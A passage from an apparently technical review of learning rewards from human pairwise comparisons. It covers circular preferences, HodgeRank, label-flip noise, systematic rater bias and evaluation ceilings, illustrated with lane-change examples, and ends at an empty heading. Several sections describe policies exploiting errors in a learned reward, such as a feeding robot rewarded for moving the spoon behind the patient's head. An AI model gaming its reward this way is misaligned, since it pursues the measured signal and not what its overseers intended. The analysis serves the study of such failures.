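| Labels for A–B, B–C and A–C | Fitted rewards of A, B and C | Predicted chance of choosing A over C |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 50% |
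| 200, 200, 100 | 0.53, 0, −0.53 | 74% |
| 100, 100, 200 | −0.42, 0, 0.42 | 30% |

In the second row, A has the highest reward. A policy trained on this reward would learn to move quickly into the shortest gap, even though the rater rejects that clip every time it appears beside the one with the longest gap. In the third row, the ranking is reversed. The rater's answers are the same in all three rows, and only the research team's choice of pairs differs. The team would conclude that this rater cares about speed if it mostly compared similar clips, perhaps because those seem most informative, and about the gap if it mostly compared very different ones.

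### Separating the ranking from the cycles

HodgeRank, a method from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), measures how much of a set of comparisons a single ranking can explain. For each pair it takes a signed number Y, such as the vote margin, which is positive if the first clip wins and negative if it loses. It then finds the scores R that minimise

the sum over pairs of (R(A) − R(B) − Y(A, B))²,

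usually with more weight on pairs that have more labels. Whatever the scores can't explain is the cyclic part.

Suppose A beats B by a margin of 0.6, B beats C by 0.4, and C beats A by 0.2. With three equally weighted pairs, the cyclic part is the average margin around the circle, (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4. Subtracting it from each margin leaves A ahead of both B and C by 0.2, with B and C level, and the best scores differ by these amounts. The cyclic part accounts for 0.48 of the total squared margin of 0.56, or 86%, so the ranking is not very trustworthy. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) calls this comparison a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

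With more clips, the method splits the cyclic part into two components. One comes from triads, and the other comes from longer loops, such as A over B over C over D over A, where nobody compared A with C or B with D. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) points out that an analyst can make any clip in a longer loop the winner by deleting the comparison it lost. The longer-loop component disappears if the compared pairs include enough triads to fill in every loop.

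The cyclic part is only an indirect measure of circular preferences, because it also contains ordinary labelling noise. If a rater tosses a coin once for every pair among n clips, the cyclic part averages 1 − 2/n of the total, or 80% for ten clips. It also depends on the choice of Y. For raters who share one reward function, with three clips spaced three units apart, applying HodgeRank to vote margins gives a cyclic part of 8%, because margins can't go above 1. Using the logarithm of the odds instead gives a cyclic part of zero.

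These limits apply to one of the few measurements on video. *On Evaluating Perceptual Quality of Online User-Generated Videos* (2018) used HodgeRank on comparisons of picture quality and found a total inconsistency of 67%. Much of this probably came from near-ties, since viewers found it relatively hard to choose between videos of similar rank. The figure doesn't mean that two thirds of the triads were circular. Judgements of driving could be more circular because they involve more attributes, or less circular because some driving is plainly dangerous.

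### Preference models without a single score

A model can represent cycles if it scores pairs instead of individual clips. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a general form that replaces the difference R(A) − R(B) with a function v(A, B), which measures how strongly someone prefers A to B. The only requirement is that v(B, A) = −v(A, B), so that swapping the clips reverses the preference. The probability of choosing A is then the logistic function of v(A, B).

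Tversky's additive difference model, for example, converts the difference on each attribute into a number and adds the results. Suppose that, for a rater watching the three lane changes above, a 10-metre advantage in the gap counts for 0 and a 20-metre advantage for 3, while each 10 km/h of extra speed counts for 1. Then v(A, B) = 1, v(B, C) = 1 and v(A, C) = 2 − 3 = −1. The model predicts a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 73%. If the gap advantage counted in proportion to its size, as speed does, the model would reduce to a single score and the cycle would be impossible.

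A model that allows a separate value of v for each pair can fit circular labels as closely as any others, and it doesn't represent a firm rule as indifference. But it needs more data. For 20 clips, 19 reward differences are enough to fix a single score, while the 190 possible pairs could each have their own value of v.

The greater difficulty is in training a policy, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each drive so that it can average over many drives and make the better ones more likely. A preference between two drives doesn't supply that score. One could compare every new drive with a fixed reference clip, but in the cycle above, A scores highest when the reference is B, B when it is C, and C when it is A, so what the car learns depends on the choice of reference. Averaging over all possible reference clips removes this dependence, but it produces a single score again, and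 A, B and C come out equal.

Another approach treats training as a contest between policies and looks for one that no rival beats more than half the time. For a perfect cycle, the solution is to choose among the three lane changes at random with equal probability. A policy trained only to beat its previous version would go from C to B to A and back to C, with the rater preferring each version to the one before it.

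### Study designs that can detect cycles

Circular triads can be detected only in closed triads, which are sets of three clips where raters compared all three pairs, and many datasets contain none. If a team divides 2,000 clips into 1,000 separate pairs, every clip has only one opponent, and any set of labels fits some ranking perfectly. If the team instead draws 1,000 different pairs at random, so that a clip can appear in more than one pair, the dataset still contains only 0.17 closed triads on average. The same number of pairs drawn from 100 clips contains about 1,330.

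Methods that save labelling effort can also hide circular judgements. *Transforming Video Subjective Testing with Training, Engagement, and Real-Time Feedback* (2026) proposes comparing videos in a chain, so that the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of videos rather than its square. In a simple chain, where each clip is compared only with the next one, HodgeRank would give a cyclic part of exactly zero whatever the raters answered.

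Similar clips in different pairs can still provide indirect evidence of circular judgements. If raters choose the clip with the faster car when the gaps are similar, and the clip with the longer gap when the gaps differ widely, a model that scores pairs of clips should predict new labels better than one that gives each clip a single score.

The Reasonable Crowd data would allow a more direct check. Its 576 clips are divided into small groups by traffic situation, with an average of 18 compared pairs per group, so closed triads are almost certainly common. However, the labels that Helou and colleagues used to test their models can't contain a cycle, because they come from Bradley–Terry scores. Wherever the majority votes formed a cycle, at least one of these labels contradicts the majority. Finding such cycles would require the individual votes, which are public.

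A majority cycle in those votes could still come from consistent raters with different rankings. Testing whether individuals are circular requires each rater to judge whole triads more than once. If three clips are equally good, a guessing rater has a 25% chance of producing a cycle on a single showing, but only a 3% chance of producing the same cycle twice. For three clips one reward unit apart, the chances are 13% and less than 1%. A cycle that repeats in the same direction is therefore much better evidence of a circular rater than a high count of circular triads. This assumes that raters don't remember their earlier answers, which is why Tversky, Birnbaum and Regenwetter's team all placed other questions in between.

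Ten sets of five lane-change clips, with every pair within a set shown twice, would take 200 comparisons per rater and contain 100 closed triads. Within each set, the clips should trade one attribute against another, like the gaps and speeds in the threshold example, because clips that differ on only one attribute are unlikely to produce cycles. The clips in each pair should switch sides between showings, and raters need a way to report a tie, since forced choices between near-equal clips create cycles by chance. Researchers should also keep each rater's results separate, because an average over the crowd could hide a few people who produce most of the circular triads. It is also useful to count the circular triads that include each clip, since one confusing clip could be part of most of them. *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments* used questionnaires of 190 comparisons each to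 examine whether circular answers come from particular items and not from the set as a whole.

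## How wrong labels change the fitted reward

A reward model can't reproduce circular judgements, but wrong labels can distort the fitted reward even when every rater has a single consistent reward function. How the errors are distributed matters more than how many there are. Errors spread evenly over all pairs mostly shrink the differences in fitted reward between clips, while errors that consistently favour one kind of driving change which clips get the higher reward.

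### Noise that the model expects

Even raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly sometimes choose the worse clip, and the split between the two answers reveals the size of the reward gap. If a share p of n labels goes to clip A, the fitted gap is log(p/(1 − p)), and its standard error is about

1/√(n × p(1 − p)).

The estimated reward gap is right on average, apart from a small bias when there are few labels, and its standard error halves when the number of labels quadruples. For a true gap of 1, the standard error is 0.23 with 100 labels and 0.11 with 400.

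Large reward gaps are harder to measure. With a gap of 4, raters choose the worse clip only 1.8% of the time, so 100 labels contain about two such choices on average, and the standard error of the fitted gap is 0.75. About one in six sets of 100 labels contains no such choices, which makes the fitted gap infinite.

Most datasets spread their labels over many clips. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows how the error then depends on the number of clips, d, and the number of labels, n. The standard fit keeps the squared error of the fitted gap, averaged over all the comparisons made, below a constant times d/n. In the worst case, no other method can beat that rate by more than a constant factor. The typical error of a gap therefore shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. For 20 nearly tied clips, it is roughly 0.2 with 2,000 labels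 and 0.1 with 8,000.

The result assumes that labels are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one with a known noise level, that the true rewards lie within a known range, and that the team chooses the pairs in advance. Without a limit on the range, the error can be arbitrarily large, and the gap of 4 illustrates why. The comparisons must also connect all the clips. If nobody compares a city clip with a motorway clip, directly or through other clips, the team can't use the labels to place the two groups on one scale.

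A reward model also has to score clips that no rater has seen. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed, jerk and the length of the gap in traffic. If the features and weights have known limits, the error in the weights after n comparisons is at most a constant times √(d/n). The constant grows roughly exponentially with the range of possible rewards. The bound limits errors in the weights only to the extent that the compared clips differ. If both clips in every pair have the same jerk, even a large number of labels contains no information about the weight on jerk.

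Even when many labels favor the worse clip, they can do little harm in this setting. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels with the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from a noiseless rater's. The results followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, only slightly less closely. However, the theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only with more comparisons.

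### Random flips

Now suppose that each label has a chance e of being reversed, whatever the clips show. A rater might press the wrong key, or the software might swap the two sides. If p is the chance that the rater prefers clip A, the recorded label is A when the rater prefers A and no flip occurs, or prefers B and a flip does occur:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which corresponds to e = 5% because a random answer is right half the time. A reward model that doesn't account for flips learns a gap of log(q/(1 − q)).

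| True gap | Fitted gap, 5% flips | Fitted gap, 15% flips | Fitted gap, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 1.64 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 2.94 | 1.73 | 0.85 |

As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the better clip still gets the higher reward, but the gap between the rewards shrinks. If a fraction e of the labels flip, small gaps shrink to about (1 − 2e) times their true size, and no fitted gap can exceed log((1 − e)/e). With 15% flips, true gaps of 4 and 10 differ by only 0.1 after fitting.

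Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, proved that such shrinkage occurs when a system deliberately flips labels to protect raters' privacy. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, observed it in language reward models. As they flipped more labels, the models' predicted preferences moved towards 50%.

Compression matters when a choice offers a likely small gain but carries a risk of a rare, large loss. Suppose that overtaking a lorry at once is worth 1 more than waiting if it goes well, and 6 less than waiting if it ends in a near-collision. Overtaking is then worthwhile if the chance of a near-collision is below 14%. Raters compare each outcome with waiting, and 15% of their labels are flipped. The fitted values are 0.67 and −1.72, which keep the three outcomes in the right order, but a policy trained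 on them would overtake even when the chance of a near-collision was as high as 28%.

A few wrong labels can also greatly change the inferred reward gap between two clips that raters never compared directly, if raters strongly preferred both to a third clip. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example that can be applied to two lane changes, A and B, which raters compare only with a crash. If A beats the crash 99.99% of the time and B beats it 98% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time. If about two mistaken labels in a hundred lower A's recorded win rate to 98.01%, the prediction drops to 50%.

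Random flips preserve the balance between features only for some sets of clips. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) note in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that an ordinary fit still gets the direction of the weights right if the differences between options are symmetrically distributed. All the weights then shrink in the same proportion. Driving clips may not meet this condition. If collisions account for most of the large gaps between clips and comfort for most of the small ones, random flips reduce the penalty for collisions more than the weight on comfort.

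Flips also make each label less informative. The information that a label carries about the gap is the squared rate at which the chance of choosing A changes with the gap, divided by the variance of the answer. Without flips this equals p(1 − p). Flips multiply the rate of change by (1 − 2e) and raise the variance to q(1 − q), so the share of information that survives is

(1 − 2e)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)).

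For near-ties, p and q are both close to 0.5, so the share is about (1 − 2e)². With 15% flips it is 49%, so a team needs about twice as many labels for the same precision. At the same flip rate, the share is much lower for clear pairs. It is 29% at a gap of 2, which requires 3.5 times as many labels, and 6% at a gap of 4, which requires 16 times as many.

These figures assume that the analyst knows the flip rate and corrects for it. Without the correction, extra labels only make the estimate of the compressed gap more precise. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives an error bound for language models trained with such a correction, and the bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate. With 15% flips the factor is 1.43. Because the error falls with the square root of the number of labels, offsetting this increase again takes about twice as many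 labels. The 2023 privacy study also gives a lower bound that matches up to constant factors, so a better method would still need most of the extra labels.

### Flips that depend on the clips

Raters rarely make mistakes at the same rate on every pair, so the single rate e in the formula for q becomes a separate rate for each pair. The distortion in the fitted reward then depends on which pairs have the high rates.

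Raters probably make many of their mistakes on near-ties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which covers comparisons of chatbot replies, reports that annotation errors are more common when the rater has only a slight preference. Suppose 30% of labels flip at a reward gap of 0.5 and none at a gap of 4. In the fitted reward, the small gap shrinks to 0.20 and the large one stays at 4, so the ratio between them rises from 8 to about 20. A policy trained on this reward would give too little weight to small differences in comfort but would still avoid crashes. This is a milder fault than random flips cause.

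A flip on a near-tie is hard to detect because an unsure rater could easily have given the same label. Suppose we know the true reward gap, and a label is equally likely to be flipped or not. Luo and colleagues show that the best possible guess about whether it was flipped, based on that label alone, is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|gap|), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. This probability is 38% at a gap of 0.5 and 2% at a gap of 4.

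Automatic estimates of label noise are therefore hard to interpret. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran a program that flags suspect labels on five public language datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in one dataset and 47.8% in another, a set of judgements on Reddit posts. If nearly half of the labels in the Reddit dataset were random flips, it would contain almost no information about preferences. Many of the flagged labels are more likely to be close calls.

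Errors concentrated in one type of scene can do more harm than errors spread evenly. Suppose the true reward for moving into a long gap is 2 higher than for moving into a short one, in any weather. On dry roads 5% of labels flip, but in rain 40% flip because water on the camera hides the distance to the next car. If the reward model can distinguish the two conditions, the learned difference is 1.68 on dry roads and 0.31 in rain. The policy would then learn that gap length hardly matters on wet roads. If only a tenth of the pairs show rain, the flip rate for the whole dataset is 8.5%, so the problem is easy to miss.

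When more than 50% of labels flip, the order of the fitted rewards reverses. For example, if a camera angle makes the short gap look longer and 60% of labels flip, the fitted value of the longer gap is −0.31.

Flipped labels can also give weight to something that raters don't care about. Suppose that every pair shows one lane change to the left and one to the right, and that the longer gap is again worth 2. Raters don't care about the direction, but they see the left lane better and sometimes choose that clip by mistake. As a result, 30% of labels flip when the car moves left into the shorter gap, and none flip when it moves left into the longer gap. The two situations are equally common.

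Raters then choose the longer gap 88% of the time when it is on the left and 65% of the time when it is on the right, which correspond to reward differences of 2 and 0.63. If g is the fitted value of the longer gap and l the fitted value of moving left, then g + l = 2 and g − l = 0.63, so g = 1.31 and l = 0.69. The average flip rate is 15%, as in the middle column of the table above, but there the longer gap was worth 1.19 and moving left would have been worth nothing. If the difference between the two gaps were half as large and its value also halved, this reward model would prefer the shorter gap on the left to the longer gap on the right.

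Luo and colleagues simulated random label flips and flips tied to an irrelevant feature, at rates from 10% to 40%. With correct labels, the direction of the fitted weights was off by about 9 degrees on average. Random flips raised this error to 22 degrees, and flips tied to the irrelevant feature raised it to 34. Correcting for the overall flip rate barely changed either angle, but it brought the size of the weights closer to the true size.

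### Systematic error

In the lane example, the raters' own reward gave no weight to direction, but errors in some of the labels caused the fitted reward to include one. Raters can also misjudge the clips themselves in the same way every time.

Suppose that, as passengers, they would count 10 km/h of extra speed as a loss of 1 and 10 metres of extra room as a gain of 1. On screen, they perceive only half of each speed difference. Their choices then follow

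perceived gap = 0.5 × (effect of speed) + (effect of room).

The reward model receives the recorded speeds, so the speed weight that best fits the choices is half the true one. If the car drives 20 km/h faster in one clip than in another but has 15 metres more room, the faster clip's true reward is lower by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, but its fitted reward is higher by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A policy trained on the fitted reward would drive too fast whenever it had some extra room.

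More labels make the estimated penalty more precise but don't correct it. If raters compare clips that differ only in speed, by 10 km/h, 100 labels put the penalty at 0.5 with a margin of error of about 0.4, and 10,000 labels put it at the same wrong value with a margin of 0.04. The error does harm because raters misjudge one feature relative to the others. If they perceived only half of every difference, including room, all the weights would be halved and the ranking of clips would stay correct.

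Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how far a learned reward can go wrong when the assumed model of human behaviour is slightly off. They considered rewards learned from demonstrations instead of comparisons. In the worst case, a person whose behaviour is almost identical to the assumed model can still lead to an enormous error in the reward. Their proof relies on a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions that the dataset happens to contain, which they consider unlikely in practice.

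They also prove that if the likelihood of the observed behaviour has a curvature of at least c around its peak, the expected squared error of the reward is at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the assumed ones. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The same argument applies to the speed example, where raters choose the slower clip 62% of the time but the model with the true weight predicts 73%. The KL divergence is 0.028 and the curvature is at least 0.197, so the squared error can't exceed 0.28. The actual squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. A small error in the model of the rater therefore leads to a limited error in the reward, but in this case an error within the limit can still change which clip wins.

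Systematic disagreement leaves a trace if several raters judge the same pairs and there is an outside standard to compare them with. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, had ten experts compare 200 pairs of crystals by diagrams of their electron energies. They compared the choices with a numerical score. If two experts depart from the score independently, at rates e₁ and e₂, they should disagree with each other

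e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

of the time. At 21% each, that would be 33%. For 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, the actual disagreement was lower than the formula predicts, so the experts tended to depart from the score on the same comparisons. In a larger set of 3,504 training labels, the researchers estimated that about 5% were reversed, while 21% of the votes disagreed with the score.

Some of this extra agreement could arise because some comparisons are harder than others, so the researchers also accounted for difficulty. They concluded that the experts share a criterion that the score leaves out. A driving team could run the same test with a score based on recorded speeds and distances. But raters who all underestimate speed would produce the same pattern as raters who all know something useful.

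### Flips that a network memorises

The calculations so far assume that the reward model pools evidence from many labels, but a flexible neural network doesn't have to. If a pair has only one label, the loss on that pair falls towards zero as the fitted reward gap grows in the label's direction, even if the label is wrong. A reward with three weights can't fit each label separately, because changing a weight affects every other pair, but a network with millions of parameters can often raise one clip's reward and leave the rest almost unchanged.

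Suppose a team labels 1,000 separate pairs once each, and 150 of the labels are flipped. A network that fits every label reaches 100% training accuracy but puts those 150 pairs in the wrong order, possibly with large reward gaps. If one of them is the only pair filmed at night on a wet road, no other pair contradicts the wrong label, and the network may also misrank similar night scenes.

Pan and colleagues attribute memorisation to the form of the loss. With an error rate of e on a given example, the expected loss is

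(1 − e) × (loss on the correct label) + e × (loss on a wrong label),

so training also rewards the network for fitting wrong labels. However, this formula alone implies only compression. With unlimited labels for a pair, its minimum is at the same shrunken gap as in the table of random flips. Memorisation also requires that a pair has too few labels for the correct ones to outvote the wrong ones, and that the network is flexible enough to treat the pair as an exception. Using the same clips in several pairs should help, because a flipped label then conflicts with the other labels for those clips. The network in the lane-change study, with a hidden layer of eight units, probably had less room for memorising than a large one.

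### How a policy finds the errors

A reward model can be nearly right on average and still mislead a policy, because the policy is trained to choose the actions with the highest fitted reward. Suppose that all the available manoeuvres are equally good, and that their fitted rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The manoeuvre with the highest fitted reward is overrated by an average of 0.77 when there are ten to choose from and 1.25 when there are 100, so a more thorough search leads to larger errors.

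Real manoeuvres differ in quality, which reduces the share of the winner's apparent lead that is error. If their true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, that share is only about a fifth. Random label flips are also less dangerous here than memorised flips or flips tied to a type of scene, because random flips compress the rewards evenly, which leaves the best option in first place when outcomes are certain.

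The largest errors in a learned reward tend to occur in situations outside the training clips. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give an example with a simulated robot that feeds a patient. Their reward model, trained on 52,326 comparisons, picked the better clip in 97.6% of test pairs. But a policy trained on that model succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In most of the training clips the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further back also brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward moving the spoon back, and gave high rewards even for moving it behind the patient's head. Label noise made such failures worse, while test accuracy stayed high.

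A similar mistake can occur with lane changes. If the training clips contain gaps from 20 to 60 metres and raters prefer the longer ones, a reward model may learn that a longer gap is always better. The policy could then stay behind a lorry for miles, waiting for a gap of 300 metres. No rater expressed that preference, and test pairs drawn from the same clips would not reveal the error.

Zhu and colleagues prove that collecting more labels doesn't always solve this problem. They construct a case with four actions in which a policy that picks the highest fitted reward stays, on average, at least 0.1 below the best reward, however many labels there are. The standard fit doesn't account for how poorly the data cover some actions. A policy that marks down poorly covered actions approaches the best reward in the same case.

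Errors in the fitted reward do less harm when preferences are clear, because a small error can reorder only actions that are nearly tied. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much reward a policy loses by picking the action with the highest fitted reward. Without any condition on preferences, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the reward model's squared error, so reducing that error by a factor of eight only halves the bound. If the best action almost always wins its comparisons clearly, the bound becomes nearly proportional to the squared error, and the same reduction lowers it almost eightfold.

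### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Teams usually judge a reward model by how often it picks the clip that a rater chose in a set of test pairs. Wrong test labels distort this figure. Let a be the share of pairs on which the reward model picks the truly better clip, and f the share of test labels that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

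measured accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = f + (1 − 2f)a.

With 16% of test labels wrong, a perfect model scores 84%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 77%. A model that guesses still scores 50%, so the gap between guessing and perfect shrinks from 50 points to 34. A team that tests each model on a separate set would need about five times as many of these labels as correct ones to tell a model that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

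An error rate of 16% is realistic. If the aggregated label is taken as correct, the median rater in the Reasonable Crowd was wrong about that often. Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement between annotators of chatbot replies, which implies the same error rate if each annotator errs independently and equally often on every pair.

A model can score above the ceiling if it shares errors with the test labels. The model that is right on 90% of pairs scores 74% if its mistakes never coincide with wrong labels. If they all do, because the raters it learned from misjudged speed in the same way as the test raters, it scores 94%, while a perfect model scores 84%. A score above the ceiling can therefore be a sign that the model has learned the raters' errors.

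Compression also doesn't change accuracy, which depends only on which clip in each pair has the higher reward. The average loss on test labels does depend on the size of the reward gaps, but if test labels flip as often as training labels, the loss is lowest for the compressed reward. A model with the true gaps would then look overconfident.

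## What experiments with noisy labels have found

In theory, randomly flipping labels shrinks the gaps between fitted rewards but mostly preserves the ranking of clips. Experiments on chatbot replies roughly confirm this, since reward models kept most of their accuracy with 30% of the labels reversed. In robot simulations, however, policies failed with fewer than 3% of the labels wrong. In a third case, policies trained on human labels fell behind even though the raters had come to agree more. Differences in the type of noise, the number of labels and the outcome measured explain much of the conflict.

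| Experiment | Task | Training labels | Source of noise | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *B-Pref* | Simulated walking and robot arms | Varied | Simulated raters | Policy's return |
| Tien and colleagues | Simulated robot arms | 780 to 52,326 | Simulated raters | Policy's return, distance from the true reward |
| Shen and colleagues | Chatbot replies | About 30,000 to 200,000 | Random flips | Accuracy, calibration |
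| Luo and colleagues | Artificial choices between two actions | 16,384 | Near-random labels | Regret |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Simulated walking figure | 1,000 per task | 50 human raters per pair | Policy's return |
| *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* | Drone acrobatics | 1,000 | One human rater | Whether the drone could fly the manoeuvre |

### Accuracy with flipped labels

Shen and colleagues randomly reversed a growing share of the labels in four public datasets of chatbot comparisons, then trained reward models built on language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that accuracy is stable until 30% to 40% of the labels are reversed. At 30%, the reward models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset and the language model.

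These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because a reward model that guesses is still right half the time. If the best accuracy is 70%, guessing retains 71% of it. A model that retains 95% is right on 66.5% of pairs, so it has lost 3.5 of the 20 percentage points between guessing and the best accuracy. A model that retains 78.9% is right on 55% of pairs and has lost about 15 of those points.

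The 78.9% comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, on which three of the four language models had their worst result. Its labels were probably already noisy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an agreement of only about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, reversing a random 30% of all its labels brings the total to 38%, and at 50% the labels would contain no information.

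As more labels are flipped, the model's confidence drops well before its accuracy does. When 30% of labels are flipped and the true reward gap is 2, the predicted chance that the better option wins falls from 88% to 65%. Lower confidence can improve calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Shen and colleagues grouped predictions by probability and compared each group's average with the share of pairs in which the first reply won. On one dataset, the average difference fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped.

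The original reward model was presumably overconfident, and the noise pulled its predictions towards 50%. But a well-calibrated reward model can still be useless. If the order of the replies is random, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has a calibration error of zero, yet a policy could learn nothing from it.

### Regret with corrupted labels

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, however serious the mistake. Regret is the average true reward lost by choosing the action with the highest fitted reward. Luo and colleagues, whose bounds on regret appeared in the previous section, also measured it on artificial data. Each situation was a list of ten random numbers with two available actions, and a known formula gave each action's true reward. They replaced the true chance of preferring the first action with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 for 10% to 80% of the training pairs.

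A corrupted label is right half the time on average, so corrupting 80% of the pairs is equivalent to reversing 40% of all labels at random. The experiment covers flip rates from 5% to 40%. As the noise increased, regret on clean test data rose and varied more between runs. The pattern was the same for three reward formulas.

With only two actions, shrinking the gap between their fitted rewards can't cause regret, because the better action still has the higher reward. The networks must have put some actions in the wrong order, which happens when the labels contain too little information. At a flip rate of 40%, a label on a close pair contains 4% as much information as a clean one, so 16,384 of these labels contain about as much information as 650 clean ones.

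Luo and colleagues conclude that careful data curation matters and that filtering out ambiguous pairs may be necessary. Their experiment supports curation better than it supports filtering. They appear to have corrupted pairs regardless of how close the two actions were, so many of the bad labels were on actions with clearly different rewards. In a real dataset, raters mostly split on pairs with a small difference in reward, where a split vote is the correct answer.

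### Simulated raters with human weaknesses

Early experiments on learning from comparisons often used a perfect simulated rater, which always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues built five imperfect simulated raters for the 2021 benchmark *B-Pref*.

| Simulated rater | Rule |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model |
| Mistaken | Picks the better clip, but 10% of labels are reversed |
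| Short-sighted | Gives each moment 0.9 times the weight of the next one |
| Undecided | Answers "tie" if the two rewards are close |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if both clips are poor |

Researchers tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. The methods often produced poor policies with the stochastic and mistaken raters, who give wrong labels. But on the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, the undecided and skipping raters led to better policies than the perfect rater did.

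A perfect rater, who always picks the better clip, can be less useful than one who marks close pairs as ties, because a plain "first clip" label doesn't show how much better that clip is. If clip A is only slightly better, the perfect rater still picks it, and the loss pushes the fitted reward gap upwards just as it would for a clear win. A tie pushes the gap towards zero, which is closer to the truth.

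The short-sighted rater makes systematic errors. In a five-second clip at ten frames per second, this rater would give the first frame less than 1% of the weight of the last. When judging lane changes, they would care about how smoothly the car settled into its new lane and hardly notice whether it had cut in front of a van.

### Right on the training clips, wrong elsewhere

Tien and colleagues used similar simulated raters with the feeding robot from the previous section and with other robot tasks. Their stochastic rater mislabelled only 2.7% to 2.9% of pairs, because the clips ranged from expert behaviour to random movement, which made most comparisons easy. The reward models trained with the stochastic and skipping raters matched or beat the perfect rater's model on test accuracy but led to far worse policies. In one test, adding more noisy labels made the policy worse, although the share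 of wrong labels hardly changed.

The damage was greater when the reward model also received irrelevant features, such as the angles of the robot's joints. A plausible reason is that a flexible network can use an irrelevant feature to fit labels that the real causes don't explain. The learned reward then depends on that feature, and the policy can exploit this dependence.

To see where the fitted rewards went wrong, Tien and colleagues measured their EPIC distance from the true reward. EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and Gleave and colleagues introduced it in 2020. The calculation first removes differences between two rewards that can't affect which policy is best. Examples are a constant added everywhere, or a bonus for entering a lane that is cancelled when the car leaves it. It then takes the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations:

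EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards rise and fall together perfectly, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Doubling a reward doesn't change the distance.

The distance between two rewards depends heavily on the situations in which they are compared. In the earlier example, the fitted reward keeps rising with the length of the gap. If the true reward rises steadily up to 60 metres and then falls steadily, the distance between the two, ignoring the adjustment, is 0 on training clips with gaps of 20 to 60 metres and 1 on drives by a policy that waits for gaps longer than 60 metres.

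Tien and colleagues found a much milder version of this pattern with the feeding robot. They used both the situations in the training clips and the ones the policy reached during its own training.

| Simulated rater | Distance on training clips | Distance where the policy went |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 (correlation 0.95) | 0.130 (correlation 0.97) |
| Stochastic | 0.136 (correlation 0.96) | 0.164 (correlation 0.95) |

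The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training clips and further from it in the situations the policy reached. The differences are small and averaged over only three runs. Even a fall in correlation from 0.97 to 0.95 might ruin a policy, though, because EPIC averages over many situations, while a policy is trained to reach the few with the highest fitted reward.

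The noisy reward also tended to lead the policy further from the training clips. A measure based on KL divergence compared the situations the policy encountered with those in the clips. For the feeding robot, the difference rose from 4.7 to 13.2 with irrelevant features, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. It fell slightly in one of two tests with another robot arm.

The contrast was larger in a separate comparison of two network sizes. On the training clips, the bigger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward than the smaller network's, with a distance of 0.210 against 0.233. In the states the policy visited, the bigger network's reward was further away, at 0.707 against 0.598. It had practically no correlation with the true reward there, while the smaller network's had a correlation of about 0.29.

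The skipping rater helped in the four-legged walking task but hurt here. One likely reason is that the *B-Pref* policies kept producing new clips during training, while Tien and colleagues used a fixed set. If a rater skips every pair of poor clips in a fixed set, the reward model gets little information about which failures are worse. The lane-change study has the same weakness, because it also used a fixed set and its raters tended to avoid labelling abnormal lane changes and likely collisions.

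### Fifty raters per pair

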